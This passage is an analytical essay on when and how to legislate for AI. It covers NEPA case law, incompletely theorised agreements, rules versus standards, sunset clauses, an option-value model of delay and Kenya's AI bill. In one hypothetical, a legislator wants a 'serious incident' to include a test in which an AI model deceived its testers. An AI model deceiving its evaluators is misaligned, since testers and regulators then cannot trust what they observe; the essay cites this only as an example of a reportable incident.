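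Writing the act required Congress to make at least one clear decision about values. The Senate's version recognised a "fundamental and inalienable right" to a healthful environment. Negotiators from the two houses understood that such a right might let citizens sue over the result of a decision, and they replaced it with a weaker statement that each person "should enjoy" a healthful environment.

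Courts then had to decide what the declared policy required. In Strycker's Bay Neighborhood Council v. Karlen (1980), residents of Manhattan's Upper West Side challenged a federal agency's approval of more low-income housing in their area. A lower court held that the agency should give decisive weight to environmental concerns, including the concentration of poor households. The Supreme Court disagreed. The agency had considered the alternatives and rejected them partly because moving the project would delay it by two years, and the Court held that judges could require no more.

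Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council (1989) concerned a proposed ski resort on national forest land in Washington State that threatened a mule deer herd. The Supreme Court held that the National Environmental Policy Act "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". Once the Forest Service had properly studied the consequences, it could have approved the resort even if it expected to lose the whole herd.

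These rulings weaken the claim that passing a law settles values. Congress had declared a policy in a binding statute, but a citizen could not use section 101 to win a case about whether deer matter more than skiing. Only section 102 had much legal effect, and it governs procedure. The *UCLA Law Review* article finds that impact assessment has rarely guided decisions as its inventors hoped and has often degraded into a largely procedural requirement. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 raises the same doubt because it mostly sets out aims and duties for the government.

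One good reply from defenders of legislating first is that procedure can itself force a decision about values. In 1970 a federal judge blocked the Trans-Alaska oil pipeline, partly because the government had not written a proper impact statement under the National Environmental Policy Act. The dispute ended only in 1973, when Congress voted to exempt the pipeline from further review under the act, with Vice President Spiro Agnew breaking a tie in the Senate. Senators who would never have voted against the act's goal of harmony with nature had to choose, on the record, between oil and wilderness.

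The other reply is that Congress could have written a stronger duty, as it did four years later. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 ordered federal agencies to ensure that their actions did not jeopardise a listed species. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam in Tennessee, which had cost over $100 million, to save a small fish called the snail darter. Congress found that result too extreme. It first created a committee that could grant exemptions and then, in 1979, exempted the dam by name. The plain duty had made Congress decide how much a species was worth, first in general and then in a case where protecting one meant giving up the dam.

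The seven aims in Nyamu's bill resemble section 101, so by themselves they would settle little policy. The bill's duty to assess a high-risk system before deployment resembles section 102, though it adds a duty to reduce the risks that the assessment finds. Kenya's Parliament would settle more by stating which harms are prohibited even when a system has been assessed.

### Bad choices, quickly made

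Forcing a choice is valuable only if people choose reasonably well, as Waldron accepts. His chapter *Principles of Legislation* compares lawmaking to marriage, which the Book of Common Prayer says people should not enter "carelessly, lightly or wantonly", and warns that hasty legislation may do injustice. His case for legislatures assumes that they debate seriously, and one that rushes a bill through without reading it loses much of its claim to respect.

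Haste is a weaker objection in Kenya than it looks, and delay was a larger risk. The committee had the bill for about six months, enough time to draft lower fines and an exemption for satire.

British experience points against Orembo's complaint about narrow sponsors. In the 1960s parliament abolished the death penalty for murder, legalised most private homosexual acts between men in England and Wales, and liberalised abortion. Waldron admires the quality of those debates. All three laws began as bills from individual members (Sydney Silverman, Leo Abse and David Steel). The governments of the day preferred not to take responsibility for such divisive questions, but they gave the bills time, and members voted according to conscience.

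Some of these reforms followed official policy work. A committee under John Wolfenden recommended the change on homosexuality in 1957, ten years before parliament acted. On the death penalty, however, the government had told a royal commission to consider how to limit hanging, not whether to abolish it. Silverman's act then ended hanging for murder for a trial period of five years, and both houses made the change permanent in 1969. Narrow sponsorship did these bills no harm because each dealt with a single moral question that every member understood. A bill that regulates every use of AI in the economy requires far more of its sponsor, and Nyamu's has gaps as a result.

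The most troubling problem is that legislators may have a personal stake in the choice. Orembo reports that Kenyan politicians, worried by young people's political satire, have threatened to limit the use of AI in political communication. In May 2025 the authorities arrested Rose Njeri, a software developer who had built a tool that helped citizens email objections to a parliamentary finance committee. In a law on AI images of politicians, legislators would be deciding how much satire of themselves to allow.

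Leaving the matter to the ministry would not remove that conflict, since ministers are also targets. Having no AI law would not protect the satirists either, because prosecutors can already charge them under Kenya's cybercrime act. They charged Benson Ashiko under it over a post depicting President Ruto's funeral. An exemption for satire would probably have to come from parliament or the courts, because a policy document can't change what the act makes criminal.

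## The case that law can act without agreed values

Supporters of a prior policy and supporters of early legislation agree that somebody has to choose between competing values, but disagree about whether a ministry or a parliament should do it. A third camp thinks legislators can often pass a good law without making that choice. Legislators who disagree about why the state should regulate AI may all agree that a hospital must report a death caused by a diagnostic system, and the statute only needs to state that duty.

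### Agreeing on the rule but not the reasons

Cass Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, observed that people in legal disputes usually try to agree on an outcome and a fairly narrow reason for it, and leave deeper principles alone. He calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. Two judges may both rule that an employer cannot sack a worker for reporting a crime, even if one cares about the worker's freedom of conscience and the other wants the police to catch criminals. When people get stuck on an abstraction, Sunstein argues, they turn to something more particular. He thinks this habit keeps societies stable and lets people who differ deeply show each other respect.

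People can also agree on abstract words while disagreeing about what they cover. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, found both kinds of agreement in constitutional law. A state's founders can agree on "freedom of speech" without deciding whether it protects a forged photograph of the president, while later judges agree on particular cases without sharing a theory of free speech. National AI policies mostly contain abstract agreements, such as Kenya's list of principles. Sunstein's 1995 argument instead supports texts made up of concrete duties.

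The philosopher John Rawls sought a more demanding kind of agreement. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), he began from the fact that citizens of a free society will always hold conflicting religious and moral doctrines, and argued that only oppressive state power could make them all share one. He hoped they could still share a "political conception of justice", a set of ordered principles for society's main institutions. A Catholic and an atheist might both believe that justice forbids the state to punish heresy, each for reasons drawn from their own beliefs. Rawls contrasted such a consensus with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that lasts only while it suits both sides.

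Rawls's citizens disagree about ultimate beliefs but share principles they can use to justify decisions to one another, while Sunstein's judges may not share even the principles. A settled normative policy, meaning one the main parties accept, would be a small-scale version of what Rawls wanted, because it would rank the values at stake and people with different outlooks would endorse the ranking. Rawls admitted that such a consensus is often impossible until firmly held beliefs change, so waiting for one could delay an AI bill for a very long time. But his worry about truces also applies to Sunstein's agreements, because legislators who support a clause for unrelated reasons have little to keep them in agreement when circumstances change.

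### Stix and Maas on AI policy

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied the idea to AI researchers, who seemed to them split between people worried about present harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and those worried that much more advanced AI could one day threaten whole societies. Stix and Maas feared that policymakers would treat a quarrelling field as a set of interest groups and ignore it.

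Their evidence for this fear is historical. A public dispute in 2003 between the nanotechnology researchers Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley left the public with a caricature of the field. By contrast, scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s remained largely agreed on concrete goals, persuaded officials, and helped prepare the way for a 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. These cases fit the argument, but both governments also had strategic reasons to sign the treaty, so it's hard to say how much the scientists' unity contributed.

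Stix and Maas recommend an incompletely theorised agreement when a disagreement looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. They suggest four areas for AI: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, international rules on military AI, protection against AI-made disinformation, and limits on opaque systems that steer people's behaviour. On research norms, for example, one person may fear that criminals will exploit a language model and another may fear the eventual open release of far more powerful systems, yet both can support more caution before publication. Stix and Maas also expect such policies to last longer, because a policy that people with different forecasts can all support has to work whether or not AI advances quickly.

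They admit several limits. Such agreements may be brittle because nobody has worked out how far they extend, so a new question can suddenly split the parties. The agreements are also a stopgap, and people who rush into one policy may cut short a conversation that would have led them all to prefer another. Stix and Maas also point out that people can dispute whether AI is urgent enough to justify the method, as those who want to wait would.

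Their most serious worry is that the parties will agree only on something vague, for example that developers should act responsibly. They call this a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario" because the parties stop arguing about principles and still get no usable policy. Clause 32 of Kenya's AI bill, on enhancing human capabilities, is this vague, since a trade unionist and a call-centre owner could both vote for it.

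### Three legislators and a reporting duty

Suppose a bill requires companies to report serious AI incidents to a regulator within fifteen days. One legislator backs it to protect consumers, another for national security, and a third because they fear an AI system could cause a catastrophe. They can agree on who reports, to whom and by when without discussing their motives.

Defining a serious incident is harder, but the legislators can probably manage it. The first wants to include thousands of wrongful loan refusals, the second the theft of a model's files by a foreign state, and the third a test in which a model deceived its testers, even though nobody was harmed. The bill can list all three. The legislators can agree easily because the companies bear the cost of each addition and no legislator has to give anything up.

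On other questions, one legislator's wish rules out another's.

| Question | Consumer protection | National security | Fear of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the reports? | The public, so buyers can avoid a bad product | A few officials, so attackers learn nothing | Other developers and foreign regulators, so nobody repeats the mistake |
| When can the regulator halt a model? | After it has harmed customers | Very rarely, since foreign rivals would gain | Before any harm, if there is evidence of danger |

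Sunstein's method is to make the question more specific. In the case of publication, the bill could tell the regulator to share reports with other developers in confidence and, after ninety days, publish a summary that leaves out any details that would help an attacker. All three legislators might accept this, although an official would then have to settle part of their disagreement by deciding which details to leave out.

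The power to halt a model is harder to agree on, because the legislators disagree about how much a country should give up to prevent a harm that hasn't happened yet. A more detailed clause would still have to specify how much evidence the regulator needs, and the second and third legislators would choose opposite extremes. They could drop the power and pass only the reporting duty. That would keep the coalition together, but it would largely give the security legislator, who wanted models halted very rarely, the desired result without a vote.

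### Rules and standards

Legislators who can't agree on a precise duty often settle for a general one, which postpones the decision about exactly what the law requires. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) defines a rule as a law whose content officials fix before people act, and a standard as a law whose content they fix afterwards, when they apply it. (Standards in this sense are unrelated to the technical standards that engineers write.) A ban on driving above 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. Both require somebody to weigh shorter journeys against deaths. A legislature or agency does this in advance when it sets the speed limit, whereas a court applying the standard does it after a crash.

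Kaplow treats the choice partly as a matter of cost. A rule costs more to write because lawmakers must study the problem in advance, while a standard costs more each time someone has to interpret it. Rules therefore suit situations that come up often in the same form. A lender that scores a million applicants a year needs to know beforehand what the law requires, and the government can reasonably spend money working that out once. For a rare or unforeseen harm, it may be cheaper to let a court decide when the harm occurs, provided the harm is small enough that a remedy afterwards is still worth something.

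Colorado's 2024 AI act relied on a standard, requiring the makers of high-risk systems to take "reasonable care" that their products did not discriminate against consumers. Researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them mutually exclusive (Curl and Rozenshtein, *Mapping AI Policy*, 2026).

Equal error rates can conflict with equal default risk among approved applicants. Suppose 100 people in each of two districts apply for a loan, and 80 would repay in the first district but only 40 in the second. In both districts, a model approves three quarters of those who would repay and one quarter of those who wouldn't, so its error rates are equal. It approves 65 people in the first district, 5 of whom default, and 45 in the second, 15 of whom default. An approved applicant from the second district is about four times as likely to default. If the lender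 wants approved applicants to carry the same risk in both districts, it has to be stricter in the second and turn away more people who would have repaid. While the districts repay at different rates, the model can't have both equal error rates and equal risk unless it never approves anyone who would default.

Colorado's legislators could vote for "reasonable care" without choosing between these tests. They left the choice to the state's attorney general, whom they put in charge of enforcement, and in the meantime each lender could choose its own test. They later delayed the act until at least June 2026, so for two years nobody had to choose officially.

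The reporting bill uses both rules and standards. Its fifteen-day deadline is a rule, and "serious incident" is a standard until the bill lists examples. Standards make it easier to build a coalition, but Stix and Maas's worry about vague agreement applies most to them.

### Four ways to make a law provisional

Legislators who can't agree permanently may agree for a while if the question will be reviewed later. They have four main tools for this, and the important difference between them is what happens if no one acts.

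| Tool | Who acts | When | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review clause | A minister or agency re-examines the law and reports to the legislature | By a fixed date, often repeatedly | The law continues unchanged |
| Sunset clause | The legislature votes on renewal | Before a fixed date | The law ends |
| Power to update by regulation | A minister or agency changes definitions, lists or thresholds | Usually at any time | The old version stays in force |
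| Limited trial | The legislature or regulator extends the trial or makes it permanent | Before the trial period ends | The previous law applies again |

Nyamu's bill includes a clause requiring a review every three years. If the minister missed the deadline, a citizen might persuade a court to order a report, but no court could order parliament to act on it.

Sunset clauses come in two types, according to the Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026). A specific clause ends one statute, or part of it, on a set date. A general sunset law requires regular review of a state's agencies or programmes, which Texas does through its Sunset Advisory Commission. Reviews in American states typically come every four to twelve years (Baugus and Bose 2015), and legislative staff or state auditors usually carry them out before legislators vote.

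Updating powers are quicker to use because the legislature doesn't have to pass a new act, but a minister may never use them. If Kenya's minister never wrote the risk criteria for Nyamu's bill, a lender might not know whether it had a high-risk system. Under Kenya's Statutory Instruments Act of 2013, regulations also generally lapse after ten years. The bill has no expiry date, so its penalties could stay in force after the criteria that show whom they apply to have lapsed.

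A time-limited trial can cover a whole country. Sydney Silverman's act suspended hanging for murder in Britain, and hanging would have returned if parliament had done nothing by the end of July 1970. The end date made it easier for members who doubted abolition to vote for it. AI trials are usually much smaller. In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets selected firms test a system under supervision for a limited period, sometimes with lighter duties.

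A sunset clause favours people who would prefer no law, because the law expires if the legislature is deadlocked. A review clause favours the law's supporters, because the law stays in force unless the legislature agrees to change it. Legislators who have put off the argument about values will therefore have part of it when they choose between the two clauses.

### Whether sunsets make legislators think again

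Congress has sometimes renewed Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act routinely and sometimes fought over it. The section lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, and the agencies also pick up messages that Americans exchange with those foreigners. Congress passed it in 2008 with an expiry date and renewed it almost unchanged in 2012. In 2024 the House came within one vote of requiring the FBI to get a warrant before searching the collection for Americans' messages, and Congress renewed the power for only two years.

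That deadline gave reformers leverage. In April, Guariglia (2026) reported in *Keep Pushing* that a bipartisan group of lawmakers was holding out for a warrant requirement and that the result was only a ten-day extension. Guariglia was writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that wants reform. By 12 June the power was about to expire, and another attempt at a temporary extension had failed with opposition from both parties, according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). Under a permanent law, supporters of the existing arrangement could have refused to schedule a vote.

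The June debate was about more than privacy. CBS News' *House to take up last-minute extension of key FISA spy power* (2026) reported that an uproar over Bill Pulte's appointment as acting director of national intelligence could doom the vote. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) noted that the effect of expiry was also in dispute. Sunsets force a vote at a set time, and legislators bring to it whatever else they are arguing about that week.

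Texas had a starker case in 2017, when the medical board that licenses its doctors was due for renewal. The lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, held up the renewal to press the House to pass a bill on which toilets transgender people could use. The regular session ended without a deal. The governor called a special session, and legislators then quickly extended the board and let the toilet bill die. No one involved was reconsidering how Texas should license doctors. Mercatus Center's *Sunset Clauses Lead to Political Power Plays, but Some Good Government* describes sunset review as mainly a legislature's way of keeping agencies in line, with some good government as a side effect.

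Most sunset reviews attract far less attention. Many American states adopted general sunset laws from 1976 on. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* argues that the gains probably came early, when reviewers cleared out a backlog of agencies that did little. Later, agencies learned how to survive a review and the process became routine. By the 1990s enthusiasm had faded, and several states repealed their laws or replaced them with performance audits. The institute attributes the disappointing results to the lack of any real threat of closure.

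Scholars of temporary laws are cautious about general conclusions. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, thinks they are useful in certain well-specified fields but have a potential political dark side. The 2001 tax cuts illustrate the dark side, because Congress gave them an expiry date largely to satisfy Senate budget rules and later made most of them permanent. Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit (2019), in *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation*, similarly separate the use of temporary laws as a regulatory tool from their political uses. Bar-Siman-Tov (2018) also complained, in *Temporary legislation, better regulation, and experimentalist governance*, that there is much more theory than evidence.

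The American cases suggest that a sunset clause leads legislators to reconsider a law when expiry is a believable threat and an organised group wants the law changed. An AI reporting law would probably meet the second condition, but mostly through the companies that have to file reports. They would know exactly when the law was due to expire, and few consumers would.

### What a review would measure

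Frazier, an AI law fellow at the University of Texas, wants every AI statute to include a sunset clause, require independent studies on a fixed schedule, and set automatic triggers for amendment if the law misses its objectives. This is more rigorous than an ordinary review clause, but it depends on the legislature having objectives to measure the law against.

Three legislators who backed the same bill for different reasons would struggle to agree on whether it worked. If the number of reported incidents doubles in two years, the consumer advocate may conclude that products are getting worse, while the security-minded member concludes that companies have started to comply. The member who fears catastrophe can't point to a reduction in something that has never happened. Leaving their reasons out of the bill made it easier to pass but harder to evaluate. The legislators could ask the reviewers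 to report separately on each aim, which would at least show where they disagree.

Curl and Rozenshtein similarly ask how anyone can write a law to achieve an end without knowing what the end is. Sunstein's supporters can reply that each legislator knows their own end, and that the reporting duty serves all three ends even though the legislators don't share one. This reply works for the duty to report but not for the power to halt a model, because each end requires a different clause there.

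### Where the disagreement goes

The main objection to Sunstein's approach is that legislators who agree only on wording pass the conflict on to people with less authority to resolve it. For example, the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks until what remains is "acceptable", a word that members of the European Parliament could all support. The European Commission then asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards for these duties. Once the EU publishes a reference to such a standard, companies that follow it are presumed to comply. But deciding how many missed tumours are acceptable in a cancer-screening tool is partly a medical question and partly a moral one. Large companies can afford to send engineers to years of committee meetings, but most patients' groups can't. The EU funds representatives of consumers and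 trade unions to take part, but national standards bodies cast the votes.

Supporters can answer that officials and judges decide with real cases in front of them, which legislators lack. A regulator who has read two hundred incident reports is better able to judge which details help attackers than legislators who have to guess. The alternative is often no statute, which leaves companies to decide alone what to disclose. Settling even an incomplete rule also lets people plan, as Alexander and Schauer argued about law in general.

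In *Incomplete Ideal Theory*, Berg (2019) gives a philosophical version of this defence, explaining how a society can keep improving when its members disagree about the ideal. Fixing one problem at a time without an ideal may move a society further from where it should end up, because a change that looks good alone can make the whole worse. But an approach that requires a complete ideal can't handle disagreement about it. Berg proposes working with an incomplete ideal and making progress through a series of incompletely theorised agreements. For AI, this would mean treating each statute as a step that later legislators can correct, which requires the early steps to be reversible.

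How well such a law works depends on the people who apply it. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-round survey of 29 European AI experts, run in mid-2024, which found a consensus that durable AI regulation would depend more on implementation and enforcement than on technical details or scope. The panel was small and included very few people from industry, so this is informed opinion, but it fits the reporting example. Once the bill leaves a regulator to interpret "serious" and "would help an attacker", the regulator's budget and the choice of its head affect the outcome as much as the clauses do. The three legislators would probably disagree about both. One would appoint a consumer lawyer, another an intelligence officer, and the third a scientist who studies dangerous AI.

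## The case for waiting, and how hard early statutes are to undo

People who would delay both an AI policy and an AI statute think that existing law already covers most of the harm AI does, and that a government that legislates early may be stuck with its first guess.

### What general law can already do

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) is a full statement of this view, which Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, calls "a defense of doing less". It argues that old, general bodies of law can govern new technology: tort law (which makes people pay for harm they cause), contract law, due process and criminal law. Dickinson thinks these rules last because they name no technology.

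A Canadian case fits the argument for waiting. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family, and it wrongly told him he could claim the discount after his flight. The airline refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages under the ordinary rule on negligent misrepresentation, without needing a statute that defined chatbots.

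Moffatt knew what the chatbot had told him and what the mistake cost, but a Kenyan whose loan application an AI model rejects usually knows neither how the model works nor whether it treats similar people better. To sue, people must be able to see the harm, trace it to a defendant and afford a lawyer, so general law works best for visible harm to identifiable people. Several of Dickinson's own topics involve such harm, including defamation by language models and deepfakes.

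Dickinson also describes past alarm about new media. The Catholic Church first welcomed the printing press and later required papal permission for new books. In 1899 the *Brooklyn Daily Eagle* warned that magazines would spread a "brain-rot contagion". In 1954 a US Senate subcommittee held hearings on whether comic books turned children into delinquents. Dickinson thinks that each time, people marvel at the invention, become afraid and then call for rules.

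All of these are media, and most people now think the fears were silly. The list omits leaded petrol, where the fears were justified. Public health experts warned the US government about it in the 1920s, but private lawsuits did not stop its sale, and serious federal limits came only in the 1970s. The comic book story also complicates the argument for voluntary codes over statutes. Congress passed no law, but publishers feared one and adopted a code that severely restricted American comics for decades.

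Dickinson's argument about knowledge is better. Drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that legislators can't gather the scattered, fast-changing information that a precise rule requires, so they write down answers "before the questions have even stabilized". They then depend on experts, many of whom work for the companies being regulated. The resulting rules can favour large firms, which can afford to comply. When Mississippi required social media platforms to verify their users' ages, the small platform Bluesky stopped operating there, and Mastodon, another small competitor, said it didn't have the means to comply.

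He accepts changes to the law that are "rare, modest, and general". A short provision requiring all lenders to explain loan refusals might meet that test, but most of Nyamu's bill would not.

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, has long argued for light regulation. In *Humanism, Ethics, and Responsible Innovation*, Thierer (2020) asks those who want to act early to show that the harm is highly probable, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic, or meets one of a few similar conditions. Otherwise, he thinks people should learn by trial and error, with the help of soft law, meaning guidelines and codes that courts don't enforce. Because any one condition is enough, his test would allow early rules against an unlikely catastrophe.

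Thierer cites Google Glass, the smart glasses Google launched in 2013, as evidence that people can push back against a technology without a statute. Critics called its wearers "Glassholes", privacy groups objected, and within two years Google had withdrawn the consumer version. The $1,500 price may have mattered as much as the protests. People are also less likely to object to a model that scores their loan applications, because they can't see it as they could see the glasses on somebody's face.

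Thierer complains on the blog Technology Liberation Front that scholars who cite Collingridge's dilemma to justify early control "rarely provide a detailed blueprint". This is a fair criticism of much academic writing, but it doesn't apply to Kenya, where senators are considering a bill with numbered offences. They must decide whether to pass it now or wait for a better one.

### Waiting as an investment decision

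Law-and-economics scholars make a more exact case for waiting by comparing a statute to a factory. The builder can't recover the money if the factory proves useless, doesn't know how useful it will be, and could build it later. The option to wait then has value, because the builder may learn something that prevents a bad investment. Adding up only the expected costs and benefits of building today leaves this value out.

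Suppose a country wants lenders to audit their credit-scoring models and must choose between two audit tests. One catches unfair refusals, while the other misses them and drives lenders out of poor districts. A law with the right test is worth 10 points per period, and a law with the wrong one −6. Legislators have a 0.6 chance of choosing the right test today, and the example lasts two periods.

If they legislate now, the first period is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 6 = 3.6 points on average. By the second period, they know from experience whether they chose well. If they did, the law brings another 10 points. If they didn't, they can amend it, which loses K points and leaves them with 10 − K. That is better than keeping the wrong law as long as K is below 16. The average total is then 3.6 + 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (10 − K), or 13.6 − 0.4K.

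If they wait, they have no law in the first period and then learn which test is right. Waiting may also cause a loss h, for example because lenders build their branches around unaudited models, so the total is 10 − h. For K up to 16, legislating now is therefore better whenever K is below 9 + 2.5h.

| Cost of amending (K) | Value of legislating now | Waiting is better if it costs (h) |
|---|---|---|
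| 0 | 13.6 | never better |
| 5 | 11.6 | never better |
| 9 | 10 | equal at h = 0, otherwise worse |
| 12 | 8.8 | less than 1.2 |
| 16 or more, or no amendment possible | 7.2 | less than 2.8 |

Legislators with a 40% chance of being wrong should still act now if fixing a mistake would subtract less than 9 points, almost a full period's benefit from a good law. If they can never fix it, the early law is worth 7.2 points and waiting is worth 10 − h. Most of the disagreement between Dickinson and the supporters of early legislation could therefore come from different beliefs about how hard mistakes are to fix (K), even if they agree about how little legislators know.

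The example favors waiting because it assumes that a year's delay reveals the right audit test, and delay alone doesn't do that. Suppose instead that waiting reveals the answer with probability q and otherwise leaves legislators with the same 0.6 chance of choosing correctly. With h at zero, waiting is worth 10q + 3.6(1 − q). That is better than passing a law nobody can amend only when q is above about 0.56. If waiting also lowers its value by one point, q has to be above about 0.72. A country that passes no law but pays researchers to test credit models might reach that level. A country that only postpones the bill probably won't, and it will also miss the audit reports that an early law would have produced.

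The example also assumes that parliament returns to the subject. If it passes the right law in the second period only with probability s, waiting is worth 10s, assuming no other drawbacks. Waiting is then better than an unamendable early law only if s is above 0.72, which is a lot to expect from a legislature with a full timetable.

Elections can push legislators to act too soon. Members who expect to face voters before the second period may count its benefits at half their value. For them, an unamendable law passed now is worth 3.6 + 1.8 = 5.4 points, and waiting, if the delay does no harm, is worth 5. They would legislate now, even though waiting is worth 10 points to the country as a whole and the law only 7.2.

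Citizens' reactions complicate the timing further. Fagan and Khan, a law professor and an economist, model a government that must decide when to act before a crisis of unknown date. When public and private precautions work best together, a government that moves too early or too late can lead citizens to invest less in protecting themselves. A bank might build its own audit system if it expects the state to set up a competent auditor, but do nothing if it expects the state to handle everything.

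### How often legislatures undo what they passed

Nobody knows the value of K for a future AI act, but researchers have measured how long other laws last. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff collected the history of more than 800 state policies put to referendums since 1900 in which the vote fell within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. A measure that won 50.4% of the vote probably differs little from one that won 49.6%, except that the first became law. Any large difference decades later between the measures that narrowly passed and those that narrowly failed is therefore likely to come from the vote itself.

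Passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points, according to the abstract in *Persistence in policy* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. After a century, just under 80% of narrowly passed policies were in force, compared with just under 40% of narrowly defeated ones. Freitas-Groff found a similar pattern in smaller samples of legislation and foreign referendums.

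He attributes this mainly to inattention. A referendum makes people think about a subject for a few months, and afterwards most of them stop. Policies that affected many people directly, or that newspapers covered heavily before the vote, persisted less. That suggests a general AI act would be easier to reopen than the average policy decided by state referendum, because people will keep arguing about AI. An obscure clause inside the act may not be, since few people would be paying attention to it.

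The findings also count against waiting. Most of the narrowly defeated policies were still not in force a century later, so a decision not to act can be as lasting as a decision to act. Senators who drop a bill to get a better one later can't count on getting it.

The study provides limited evidence about K. It has too few observations on any one subject to show whether technology laws are unusual. It also counts a policy as in force if some version of it survives, so it would record a law as persisting even if the state had rewritten half its definitions. Survival also doesn't prove that a policy was too hard to amend, since many of the surviving policies may have been worth keeping.

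Suppose that, in the two-period example, amending a law involves no loss but legislators correct a wrong law only with probability r. Legislating now is then worth 7.2 + 6.4r, which beats waiting with no loss from delay when r is above about 0.44. A better measure would therefore be the share of bad laws that legislatures repair, but Freitas-Groff's data don't separate good laws from bad ones.

Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, tracked how long the original bargains in significant federal statutes lasted. Laws written by diverse coalitions were less durable than those written by strong, unified ones. The likelihood of later amendment also depended on whether different parties controlled the presidency and Congress, how far apart the House and Senate were ideologically, court rulings, later politics and features of the law itself.

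This is some comfort to the three legislators who pass an AI reporting duty for different reasons, because their bargain is likely to be reopened and a mistake in it may not last long. A unified majority that passes a confident AI act has more reason to worry about being wrong. A government that first gets the main parties to agree on a policy may face the same risk if the agreement turns them into a unified coalition, because their mistakes would then last along with the rest of the policy.

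Scholars disagree about how hard American statutes generally are to amend. Merrill (2018), in *Interpreting an Unamendable Text*, describes many of the most important ones as highly unamendable, including the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 and the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which sets out how federal agencies make rules. Merrill thinks political polarisation is making the problem worse. By contrast, Cross (2025), in *The Amended Statute*, ran more than seven hundred searches of the official record of federal laws and found nearly half a million amendments since the country's founding. Congress made none through the 1830s and now makes more than 8,000 a year.

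Both can be right, because a count of amendments includes changes to dates, budgets and cross-references. Congress can amend a statute every year without changing its central choice. K may therefore be small for Kenya's misnumbered reference to section 34 and very large for the decision to sort AI systems into four levels of risk.

### Four ways a statute becomes hard to change

Once a statute defines AI, contracts, insurance policies, court rulings and other statutes use the same definition, so any change to it disrupts all of them. The EU had this problem with its definition of genetically modified organisms.

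Dickinson uses an American law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, as a case study. In 1986, when few people had a computer at home, Congress made it a crime in some circumstances to exceed "authorized access" to one. Some prosecutors and courts later read the phrase to cover anyone who used a computer for a forbidden purpose, which might include an employee who checked football scores at work. The Supreme Court narrowed the phrase only in 2021, after it had been in force for 35 years, in the case of a Georgia police sergeant who had looked up a number plate for money.

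Agencies are a second reason early statutes are hard to undo. A new regulator has staff, a budget and a reason to defend its powers, but it can become too slow to use them. Dickinson draws on the legal scholar Thomas McGarity, who described in 1992 how American agencies faced so many studies, reviews and legal challenges that they avoided writing new rules. Many turned instead to informal guidance, which is quicker but gives the public less say.

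This matters for Nyamu's bill, because its main protection against error is the minister's power to rewrite the risk criteria. Kenyan ministers also have to consult before making regulations, which parliament can annul, so K is above zero even for changes that need no new act.

Groups that benefit from a statute defend it against repeal. A company that has spent millions on compliance may dislike the law and still oppose repeal, because new competitors would then avoid a cost it has already paid. Keeping the law benefits a few firms that know exactly what it is worth to them, while the cost is spread thinly across millions of customers. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that policies build their own support over time, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But his sample covers every kind of state policy, and compliance costs may matter more in an industry with a few large suppliers.

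A law becomes even harder to undo once other countries copy it. In 1996 the EU gave people who invest in making a database a fifteen-year right to stop others extracting its contents, even if the database shows no originality. The European Commission reviewed the right in 2005 and found no proven effect on database production, though publishers said the protection was crucial to them. The Commission considered repeal, but the right is still law. South Korea had meanwhile created a similar right, which a European repeal would not have removed.

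A country that copies a foreign AI statute takes on part of this problem. Its parliament can amend the copy, but foreign firms and investors may prefer the version they know. If the original changes, local officials have to decide whether to follow, often without having taken part in the debate over the change.

### The 180-day rule for stored email

The US Stored Communications Act, part of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, contains a well-known example of a technology rule that outlasted the reasons for it. The act governs when the authorities can make a company hand over messages it stores for customers. Officers needed a warrant to get an email that had been in storage for 180 days or less, and a judge grants a warrant only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. For an older email, officers needed only a subpoena and could often delay telling the customer.

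The distinction made some sense in 1986. People dialled into a server and downloaded their messages to their own computers, and storage was expensive, so a message left on the server for six months looked abandoned. After free webmail with large storage arrived in the 2000s, people kept years of letters, contracts and photographs on a provider's servers, and the same rule gave their oldest and sometimes most private correspondence the weakest protection.

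Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026) notes that Congress had advice from its own Office of Technology Assessment and expected the act to need updating after a decade or two. But Congress put no expiry date on the 180-day rule, and in 1995 it stopped funding the office.

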